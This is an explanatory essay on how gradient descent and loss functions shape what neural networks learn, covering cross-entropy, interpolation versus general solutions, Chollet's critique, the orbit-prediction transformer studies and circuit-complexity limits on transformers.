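# Can gradient descent find general solutions, and what does the loss function let a model learn?

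## Training as fitting a probability distribution

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A new network starts with random weights, so its outputs are useless. Training changes the weights gradually until the outputs match a collection of examples. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and the first and longest part of their training is predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. Researchers disagree about whether such training can find the general rule behind the examples or can only blend between them. Both views depend on what training minimises, and the mathematics of that is settled and fairly short.

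### From weight matrices to probabilities

A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The network represents its input as a list of numbers, and each row of the table turns that list into one new number: multiply every input by the weight in the same position, then add up the results. A bias, one extra number per row, shifts the sum up or down. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, starts with a one-row case, the price of a house:

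price = w₁ × area + w₂ × age + b

Stacking such tables achieves nothing by itself. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so two matrices in a row collapse into one. Designers therefore put a simple nonlinear step between them. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in a set of lecture slides, illustrate the gain with XOR, or "exclusive or", which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single weighted sum computes XOR. Two layers manage it with small whole numbers:

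h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

For the inputs (1, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. For (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0. A language model has billions of weights and extra components for combining information from different places in the text, but most of its computation also consists of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear steps.

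The last layer of a language model produces one number, a score, for every word in the vocabulary. Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. With a vocabulary of two words, "blue" and "grey", equal scores give each word a probability of 0.5. If the score for "blue" is 0.847 higher, "blue" gets 0.7 and "grey" gets 0.3. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives the example of the context "The food was", after which a model could put high probabilities on "delicious", "expensive" or "bland".

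Before training begins, the network's designer chooses the number of layers, the size of each matrix and the nonlinear step between them. These choices fix a parametric family, which is the set of all functions the network can compute as its weights vary. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete et al., 2024) writes this family as {p_θ : θ ∈ Θ}, where θ is one complete setting of the weights and Θ is the set of all allowed settings. Training can only select a function from this family. In the house-price example, every function in the family is a flat plane, so if real prices curve upwards with area, the model cannot fit that curve, however many sales records it is trained on.

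### The gradient descent update

Picking a member requires a number, called the loss, that measures how bad each one is. The number of mistakes doesn't work well as a training loss because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, so it doesn't show which way to move the weights. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge therefore use a smooth loss for training and count errors only afterwards, on examples held back for evaluation.

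With a smooth loss L, gradient descent repeats one step:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss, so the loss falls if the step is small enough. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole gradient with an amount of computation comparable to running the network, which makes gradient descent practical with billions of weights.

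Computing the exact gradient for a single step requires a pass over the entire training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a small random batch of examples. Dive into Deep Learning explains that the average gradient over 100 random examples is a usable estimate of the average over 10 million, because its accuracy depends on the sample size, not the dataset size. Cotterell and colleagues warn that the starting weights can strongly affect both the course of training and the quality of the final model, and that both can vary a good deal between runs of the same training procedure.

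### Cross-entropy and its minimum

For text, the usual loss is cross-entropy. At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, and the cross-entropy is the average of these losses over all positions. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.693 and 0.01 gives about 4.6. These figures use natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat.

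Suppose that after some stretch of text the next word is "blue" with probability 0.7 and "grey" with probability 0.3. Call this true distribution p, and call the model's distribution q. The expected loss is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Now subtract and add the same quantity, Σ p(w) log p(w), and group the terms:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

The first term is the entropy of the data, H(p). It does not contain q, so no change to the weights affects it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, KL(p‖q). It is never negative, and the proof needs only the fact that log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Taking the sums over the words that can occur,

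−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [q(w) / p(w)] ≤ Σ [q(w) − p(w)] ≤ 0

and the two ends are equal only when q(w) = p(w) for every word. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution is the data's own distribution, and nowhere else. Saunshi and colleagues state this with a proviso that is easy to skip: it holds for every context that has some chance of occurring in the training distribution. About other contexts the result is silent.

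Here is the example in numbers.

| Probability the model gives to "blue" | Expected loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

A model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 0.693. The lowest possible loss is 0.611, and the difference of 0.082 is the KL divergence. No model of any size can get below 0.611 here, because the remaining uncertainty is in the text itself. The table also shows how cross-entropy differs from a count of mistakes. Always guessing the word the model rates most likely is right equally often whether the model gives that word a probability of 0.7 or 0.9, but the model at 0.9 is overconfident and has a higher loss than the one that splits its probability evenly.

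Dividing these figures by 0.693 converts them from nats to bits. Cross-entropy in bits is the average length of the message needed to transmit the next word with a code built from the model's probabilities. The even split needs exactly 1 bit per word and the ideal model needs 0.881. The KL divergence is the difference, about 0.119 bits per word.

Gradient descent easily finds the 0.7 in a case this small. If the only adjustable number is the score of "blue" minus the score of "grey", the slope of the expected loss with respect to that difference is q(blue) − 0.7. When the scores are equal, the slope is −0.2, so a step with learning rate 1 raises the difference to 0.2 and the probability of "blue" to 0.55, and lowers the loss to 0.658. The next step raises the probability to 0.587. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.7, where the slope is zero. The 0.7 comes from the proportion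 of examples in which "blue" came next, and the programmer never enters it.

Statisticians derive the same loss from the principle of maximum likelihood, which is to choose the member of a model family under which the observed text was most probable. The likelihood of a corpus under a model is the probability that the model gives to the whole corpus, which is a product of next-word probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and minus the average of that sum is the cross-entropy, with the frequencies in the corpus in place of the true p. Minimising cross-entropy therefore maximises likelihood. A finite corpus has slightly different frequencies from the source that produced it, so the minimum shifts a little too. The University of Cambridge notes describe "softmax cross-entropy" as a long-winded name for fitting the simplest model of discrete outcomes by the standard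 method.

If the true distribution lies outside the parametric family, no model in the family can reach the exact minimum, but training still has a meaningful goal. Cotterell and colleagues describe the best available model as a projection of the true distribution onto the family, meaning the member with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution.

### Squared error as a likelihood

When the output is a quantity, such as a price or the brightness of a pixel, the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and truth. Minimizing the sum of these squares is the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805 for fitting the orbits of comets. Four years later, Carl Friedrich Gauss asked which distribution of measurement errors would make the least-squares fit the most probable one, and arrived at the bell curve, now called the Gaussian distribution.

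The argument runs just as easily in the other direction. Assume that each observed value y equals the network's prediction f(x) plus Gaussian noise with a fixed variance σ². Then

−log p(y | x) = (y − f(x))² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

The last term and the factor 1/(2σ²) are constants, so the weights that minimise the sum of squares also maximise the likelihood. Squared error is therefore cross-entropy for a model whose predicted distribution is a bell curve centred on f(x).

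The best prediction is therefore an average. Notes from Princeton University show this for the simplest case, in which a single unknown value is measured repeatedly with Gaussian noise. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the mean of the measurements, whatever the variance. Similarly, a network trained with squared error does best by predicting the mean of the possible outputs for a given input, so when several sharp images are possible, its best prediction is a blurred average of them.

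A loss function implies an assumption about noise, and a bad assumption can badly distort the fit. Dive into Deep Learning places twenty points on the line y = 2x, changes one label to 10,000 as a typing error might, and fits a line through the origin. Squared error gives a slope of 22.88. It corresponds to normally distributed noise, which makes an error of nearly 10,000 so improbable that the best fit reduces it even though the other nineteen predictions get much worse. Absolute error, which corresponds to a noise distribution with heavier tails, gives a slope of 2.00.

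### Same loss, different mechanism

In each of these formulas, the loss depends on the weights only through the model's outputs on the training inputs. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on those inputs therefore have the same loss, even if they compute the outputs differently. For example, doubling all the weights and biases in the XOR network's first layer and halving the weights in its second leaves every output unchanged. In linear regression with more features than examples, infinitely many settings share the lowest loss. Engineers can add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, which does distinguish between such settings, but this penalty is not part of the measure of fit.

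Two models can give nearly the same probabilities while their internal representations (the lists of numbers just before the scores) differ by well beyond a change of scale. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that end in a softmax, including ordinary language models. If two such models give exactly equal probabilities for every input, then under a mild condition their representations match up to a linear transformation. The paper proves that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee such a match by constructing pairs of models whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero while their representations stay fixed, with no linear transformation connecting them.

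The gradient, however, depends on the mechanism, so internal differences that don't affect the loss can still change what training does next. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function and have the same loss. But one small step of gradient descent changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

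### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Saunshi and colleagues write that nobody can hope to learn the ideal distribution in practice, because of "optimization, statistical and expressivity limitations". A network that "cannot learn" something may face any of these limitations, and they have different remedies. XOR is small enough to examine each limitation separately. The network's output is now the score for the answer 1, and the score for the answer 0 is zero.

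Without the middle layer, no member of the family can compute XOR. The lowest loss such a network can reach is 0.693, by giving probability 0.5 for all four input pairs, and more data or longer training will not help. Adding the middle layer makes XOR expressible, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it.

XOR also has the lowest loss if the four pairs occur equally often with correct labels, and larger weights then bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. But if a tenth of the labels for (1, 1) are wrong, the model with the lowest loss assigns probability 0.1 to the wrong answer for that input.

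Gradient descent may still fail to find the solution with the lowest loss. If the two-layer network starts with every weight and bias at zero, on the balanced and correctly labelled data, every entry of the gradient is also zero. Training therefore never changes them, and the loss stays at 0.693 although far better settings exist. Random starting weights prevent this particular failure. In general, though, a solution can be expressible and have the lowest loss but not be reachable, meaning that training does not find it in practice.

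Finally, more than one function can fit the training data. If the pair (1, 1) is removed from the training set, XOR and ordinary "or" agree on the three pairs that remain, so both fit perfectly and have the same loss. The trained network's output for (1, 1) then depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one solution over others that fit equally well. This includes the network's design, its starting weights and the route that training takes.

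Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, produced this last situation in a small language model. They trained a transformer, the standard design for language models, on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. No such string can begin with "abaa", so the loss places no constraint on how the model continues that prompt. The researchers gave the model prompts that broke the ordering rule and counted how often its completions still contained equal numbers of a's and b's. This happened 43.7% of the time on average over 20 runs, compared with 0% for an untrained network. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on examples that encouraged the equal count and one on examples chosen to disrupt it. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the original, but the three models had very different rates of equal counts.

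## General solutions, and the argument that training cannot find them

A network that gets all four XOR inputs right might have learned the rule or stored four answers. We can't tell which from its outputs, because those four inputs are the whole task. Most tasks have far more possible inputs. There are ten billion lists of five whole numbers between 0 and 99, so a network that learns to sort them from a million examples has seen at most one list in ten thousand. How it handles the rest depends on the kind of solution that training found.

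### What counts as a general solution

A general solution is a procedure that gives the right answer on every input the task allows, including kinds of input absent from training. A procedure that sorts every list of five numbers but fails on lists of six is general if the task is to sort five numbers, but not if the task also includes lists of six. Saying that a model has a general solution therefore means little without specifying which inputs the task allows.

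A lookup table is the opposite extreme. It stores answers to the training examples and has no rule that extends beyond them. In the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, shows how easily training can produce one. He takes MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffles the labels, and trains a small network on the result. The training loss still falls, but performance on new images never improves, because no rule connects the images to the shuffled labels.

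Interpolation lies between a lookup table and a general solution. Suppose the task is to square a number, and the training examples are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. A lookup table has no answer for 2.5. Drawing a straight line between the neighbouring examples gives 6.5, which is close to the correct 6.25. But 20 is outside the range of the examples, and extending the last line segment that far gives 290 instead of 400. Multiplying the number by itself gives the correct answer for both.

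High test accuracy does not show which of these a network has learned. A sorting procedure that fails on one list in 5,000 gets two million of the ten billion lists wrong, but it still has about a 13.5% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 random test lists. The score also measures accuracy only on lists like those in the test.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The usual test is a set of held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. A pure lookup table fails this test, but interpolation may pass easily if the training examples are close enough together. Chollet warns that if engineers keep adjusting a model's design in response to its score on one held-out set, information about that set gradually leaks into the model, and the score overstates how well the model does on new examples.

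A harder test is to give a network longer inputs than it was trained on. Chollet claims that a network that had learned to sort five numbers would need complete retraining, on even more data, to sort ten, whereas a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. He gives no figures. A network that passes the longer-input test can't be relying on stored lists of the training length, though it may still fail at some greater length that nobody tried.

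Inputs of a new kind, such as negative numbers for a network trained only on positive ones, are even harder. A failure on these inputs is hard to interpret unless the task already determines the right answer. Chollet gives the example of an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because its training data contained no sofas. If that is the reason, the classifier also had no label for sofas, so it could not have answered correctly.

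The strongest test is to work out what the network computes by examining its weights and intermediate values. If researchers find a correct sorting algorithm, they can reason about lists that nobody has tested, which no finite set of test inputs allows. This is very difficult for large networks, so researchers often use a shortcut called a linear probe, which checks whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers reproduces some quantity of interest. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

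### Chollet's argument in premises

Chollet argues that deep learning rarely produces general solutions to tasks that need exact, step-by-step logic. His argument, in the chapter on the limits of deep learning in *Deep Learning with Python*, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A trained model is a static parametric curve. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it works like a database, which can store and retrieve information but cannot adapt to a new problem.
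2. The curve is a chain of continuous geometric transformations, since gradient descent needs a function with usable slopes. Most programs don't fit this form at a reasonable size, and discrete logic such as carrying a digit fits it especially badly.
3. Training maps inputs to targets point by point. The model will take any shortcut that fits the targets, whether or not it resembles the rule that produced them.
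4. Even when a suitable network exists, gradient descent may not find it. The transformation may be too complex, or the data needed to learn it may not be available.
5. The trained model therefore interpolates. It copes with inputs close to its training data, which Chollet calls local generalisation, and breaks down on novel ones.

Fixed weights alone do not imply this conclusion. They prevent a model from learning while in use, but it could already have learned a general procedure during training. A sorting program is also fixed once written, and it sorts lists its author never saw. Chollet himself says that a language model stores millions of small text-processing programs as well as facts. The argument therefore depends on the other three premises, which concern what the weights can express, what the loss rewards and what training can reach.

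Continuity is also a weaker restriction than it may seem. The XOR network from the previous section is a continuous function, and it returns exactly 0 or 1 on all four inputs. Continuity limits how sharply the output can change between neighbouring inputs, but discrete inputs leave room between them for the change. Chollet accepts this and compares it to fitting a polynomial through any set of points, which always works with enough coefficients. He objects that for many programs the network would be too large or too hard to learn.

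He also limits the argument to models that answer from frozen weights, not systems that search for a solution or retrain themselves while working on a problem. He says one such system, OpenAI's o3, showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence after it scored 76% to 88% on his ARC-AGI puzzles in late 2024. In the longer term, he proposes combining neural networks with program search.

Much of the supporting evidence consists of mistakes that particular models made at particular times, so it may be out of date for newer models. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, apparently because the internet is full of the version with one kilo of each. Chollet says that language models also give the standard answer to altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle, and that they fail a riddle about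 how many sisters Alice's brother has when the numbers are unusual. He says that leading language models add numbers correctly about 70% of the time without running code, but he names no model or date. He also includes a puzzle that he says no leading model could solve at the time.

Chollet expects this objection. He says companies employ more than 25,000 people to find and correct failures, so a model that now answers the steel question correctly may only have received a patch. This makes success on a famous riddle poor evidence of a general solution, and failure on it in 2022 equally poor evidence about what gradient descent can ever find. But he also predicts that small changes to a patched question will bring the failure back, which researchers can test with each new model.

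### Two meanings of "interpolation"

The conclusion that networks only interpolate seems to contradict a published result. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation using the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new input is inside the hull and extrapolates when it is outside.

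With many dimensions, almost nothing new falls inside. To be in the hull, a point must at least lie within the range of the training data on every coordinate. With 100 training points and independent coordinates, a new point does so 98% of the time on one coordinate, but only about once in six million times on all 784 coordinates of an MNIST image. The full requirement is much stricter. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull tends to one if the number of training points N satisfies

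N > 2^(d/2) / d

and tends to zero if N is smaller than that. As a rough guide, 100 dimensions would need about 11 trillion examples.

Using a network's internal representation instead of pixels did little to bring test images inside the hull of the training images. The researchers picked at random some of the 512 numbers that ResNet-18, an image network, uses to represent an image. The table gives the share of test images that fell inside the hull.

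| Image collection | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Image networks nevertheless classify new pictures well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will generalise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had made the similar geometric point that, under this definition, high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples.

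Chollet assumes that natural data lie on a manifold, a smooth, lower-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible inputs, and he uses "interpolation" to mean moving along that surface. The pixel-by-pixel average of two handwritten digits is usually not a digit, but one digit can change smoothly into another through intermediate shapes that are also digits. The two definitions disagree about points on a circle. If the training points are at 0° and 90°, a new point at 45° is halfway between them along the circle, so Chollet would call it interpolation. But no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it, so by the hull definition every new point is extrapolation, however many training examples there are.

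*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) found evidence for Chollet's picture in small networks that classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 values in a classifier's last hidden layer to a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Four or eight numbers were enough for the classifier to work as well from the reconstructed values as from the originals. In these compressed spaces, nearly all the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

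However, compression can mislead. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight standard methods for drawing data in two dimensions to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but many appeared to in the resulting pictures. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers this worry by showing that his compression kept what the classifier needed. The number of dimensions also matters a great deal. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification still involves substantial extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space.

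Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding is that distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than whether a test image fell inside the hull. He compared the two measures in a compressed space of 16 numbers, where about half the test images fell inside. Images inside the hull but far from any training example were at risk of being misclassified, while those just outside but close to an example were usually classified correctly. Chollet calls this pattern local generalisation. The experiments covered only small networks and two simple image collections.

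Neither meaning covers inputs that vary in a direction in which the training examples never varied, and so lie outside even the flat space that the examples span. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "hyperpolation" for this case. If every house in a sales record has one storey, a two-storey house is such an input. The data contain no information about the effect of a second storey, so any prediction depends on the model's inductive bias.

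Learners can sometimes extrapolate reliably. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain classes of smooth functions with very many variables, a learner can control its errors outside the region it sampled. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the function, and we cannot tell whether they hold just from knowing that a point lies outside the hull of the data.

So the 2021 result does not refute Chollet. But his claim is hard to test as stated, because nobody specifies the manifold in advance, and almost any success could count afterwards as interpolation on some suitable surface. Experiments can test the more specific claim that accuracy falls as inputs move away from the training data, which does not happen with a correct sorting program.

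### A hard case: planetary orbits

A network can also predict almost perfectly and still leave researchers arguing about whether it has learned the rule. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

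F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so predicting the next position became next-token prediction with cross-entropy loss. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on this task. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about 0.00004, compared with 0.04 for repeating the last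 known position.

The network therefore passed the held-out test. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, using what they call an inductive bias probe. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities (together called the state) determine everything that happens next. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples whose outputs were a simple function of the state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and examined its predictions on other orbits. If the original network organised orbits by their state, every copy should give similar predictions for two orbits in similar states, whichever function it had learned. The copies often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

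In a second experiment, the researchers trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

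For comparison, they gave the true state to a method that bases each prediction on the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples. The method only interpolates, but it succeeds because it measures similarity in the right quantities. Interpolation alone therefore does not explain the transformer's failure on this test. The transformer's predictions did not follow the quantities that determine the force.

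The researchers also checked whether their set-up explained the poor results. A transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better, even in an easier version of the probe that revealed two outputs from every orbit. They also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models from 2025. Each model received the positions of a planet and ten force values for each of five solar systems, and most of the predictions for the remaining points were poor. This is weaker evidence because the test was small and the researchers never told the models that the numbers were forces, so a model could have learned Newton's law and still failed to recognize that it applied.

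Whether the orbit network lacks a general solution depends on the task. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. The researchers generated the paths by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time. A network that fitted ellipses perfectly would have a general solution to the prediction task, even if it had learned nothing about force. It would fail if the task included planets that disturb one another's orbits, but Newton's law would still work.

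In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the negative result came largely from how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Treating each bin of coordinates as a separate word removes the information that neighbouring bins are close together, so the network has to relearn it. In the original trained network, a linear probe explained only 86% of the variation in position, and points on a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, making it hard for the network to compute 1/r².

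Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary continuous coordinates. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely fixed this. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

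Two positions are enough because Newton's law relates force to acceleration. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration from gravity bends the path. A network limited to two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, but it can use this formula.

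The reply leaves part of the original challenge unanswered. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, whereas in the data of Vafa and colleagues the star's mass varied by a factor of ten. Two positions are not enough to determine that mass, so a network that sees only two could not have predicted those orbits exactly. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not repeat the inductive bias probe. They suggest that the Newtonian network would handle entirely new kinds of input, but they call this speculation.

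Still, the two-position network is a static curve that gradient descent fitted to its targets point by point, as Chollet describes, and force can be read almost perfectly from inside it. Whether a network represented force or fitted ellipses depended on how many past positions the researchers gave it as input. Using more positions also made long-range predictions more accurate, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between these networks by prediction error alone would therefore have picked the one that fits ellipses.

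## What a fixed set of weights can compute

The two-position orbit network holds a force law in fixed weights, but it handles only one kind of problem. Chollet's second premise covers programs in general, and he writes in *Deep Learning with Python* that most programs cannot be expressed by any neural network. Since the 1980s, mathematicians have studied what networks can express.

### The universal approximation theorem

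The best-known result settles very little. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. It concerns a network with one middle layer of N neurons, where a neuron is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear step σ:

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance above zero, some N and some setting of the weights keep g within that tolerance of f everywhere in the region. Later proofs cover almost every nonlinear step, including ReLU.

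A lookup table can also be as accurate as you like if it divides the region into small enough cells and stores one value for each. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten cells along each axis, a function of two inputs needs 100 cells and a function of 20 inputs needs 10²⁰. The theorem likewise puts no limit on N, and for some functions N also has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

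Counting shows that some functions can only be computed by large networks. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of them. A network whose weights occupy B bits has at most 2^B settings, so it can compute at most 2^B of these functions. A network that can be set to compute any of them needs at least 2ⁿ bits of weights, which is about a billion for 30 inputs and about 10³⁰ for 100. Most functions therefore have no network of reasonable size, as Chollet claims. But there are also at most 2^B Python files of B bits, so most functions have no short program either. The fair question is whether the functions that a short, fast program can compute also have small networks.

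The theorem also gives no guarantee outside the chosen region. A ReLU network is made of finitely many flat pieces, so its output follows a straight line far enough out in any direction. Therefore no single ReLU network can square every whole number, although for any finite range, some network can square the numbers in it as accurately as you like.

### Logic gates made of neurons

Computers work with logic gates. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU neurons and weighted sums reproduce the basic gates exactly:

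NOT x = 1 − x
x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)
x OR y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

A Boolean circuit is a set of such gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Replacing every gate with its neuron and adding neurons that copy values forward to later layers gives a neural network that computes the same function. Each layer needs at most one neuron per gate or input. If the circuit's size is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, the network's size is polynomial too.

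Programs convert into circuits too. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a classical result about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If a machine runs for T steps on inputs of a given length, a circuit with about T log T gates can do the same work. For a million steps, that is about twenty million gates, times a constant. So for each input length, a network can compute what any reasonably fast program computes without being vastly larger than the program's running time.

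Chollet's own example of logic that suits networks badly is carrying a digit. Take one column of a decimal addition and let s be the sum of its two digits and the incoming carry, which is a whole number from 0 to 19. Then

new carry = max(0, s − 9) − max(0, s − 10)
digit written = s − 10 × new carry

In 4357 + 8936, the rightmost column has s = 13, so the new carry is 4 − 3 = 1 and the digit is 3. The next column has s = 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, so the carry is 0 and the digit is 9. Continuing this way gives the correct sum, 13,293. Two neurons per column compute the carry without error, and every operation is continuous. Weights can therefore express carrying, so the addition mistakes that Chollet reports must have another cause. This example does not show whether gradient descent finds such weights.

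However, this network needs more layers for longer numbers, because each column depends on the carry from the column to its right. The general construction also produces a different network for each input length, whereas one program handles every length. A transformer uses the same weights and the same number of layers for every length.

### One pass through a transformer

Each layer of a transformer updates every position in the text at the same time, using an operation called attention to collect information from other positions. A longer text requires more parallel work but the same number of consecutive steps.

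Many tasks that look sequential need only a few consecutive steps. An algorithm can sort a list by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller. Each count gives that number's place, and all the counts can be done at once. Addition also has a shortcut. A column receives a carry exactly when the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9 has digits that add up to 10 or more. Every column can check this at the same time, so the number of steps need not grow with the number of digits.

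*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. The limit involves the class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1. If a transformer stores each of its internal numbers with roughly log n bits, enough to record a position in a text of n tokens, then one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is more restrictive than log n once texts are long enough. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond anything practical.

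Tracking cups is the standard example of a problem that probably lies outside this class. Five identical cups stand in a row, someone swaps pairs of them many times, and you have to say where a particular cup ends up. With two cups, only the number of swaps matters, and a threshold circuit can count them. With more cups, the order matters too. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 moves the first cup to place 3, while the same swaps in the opposite order move it to place 2. Shortcuts that keep the depth fixed exist for three or four cups, but nobody has found one for five or more.

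Tracking objects through a list of swaps can take fewer steps than there are swaps. Combining 128 swaps in neighbouring pairs gives 64 rearrangements, combining those gives 32, and after seven rounds one rearrangement remains. Each doubling of the list adds one round. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth, and David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in it. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no fixed number of layers is enough to track five objects through arbitrarily long lists.

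The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes that difference as widely believed, but it remains unproven. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024), nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. The limit also concerns inputs that are "large enough", without giving a length at which any particular model must fail.

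*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successive rearrangements of five objects small transformers could track. The task used only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Training supplied the correct arrangement at every position, so a lack of guidance doesn't explain the models' failures. In a single pass, models with 2 layers tracked about 8 rearrangements, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110. Each doubling of depth nearly quadrupled the length, but every model had a limit.

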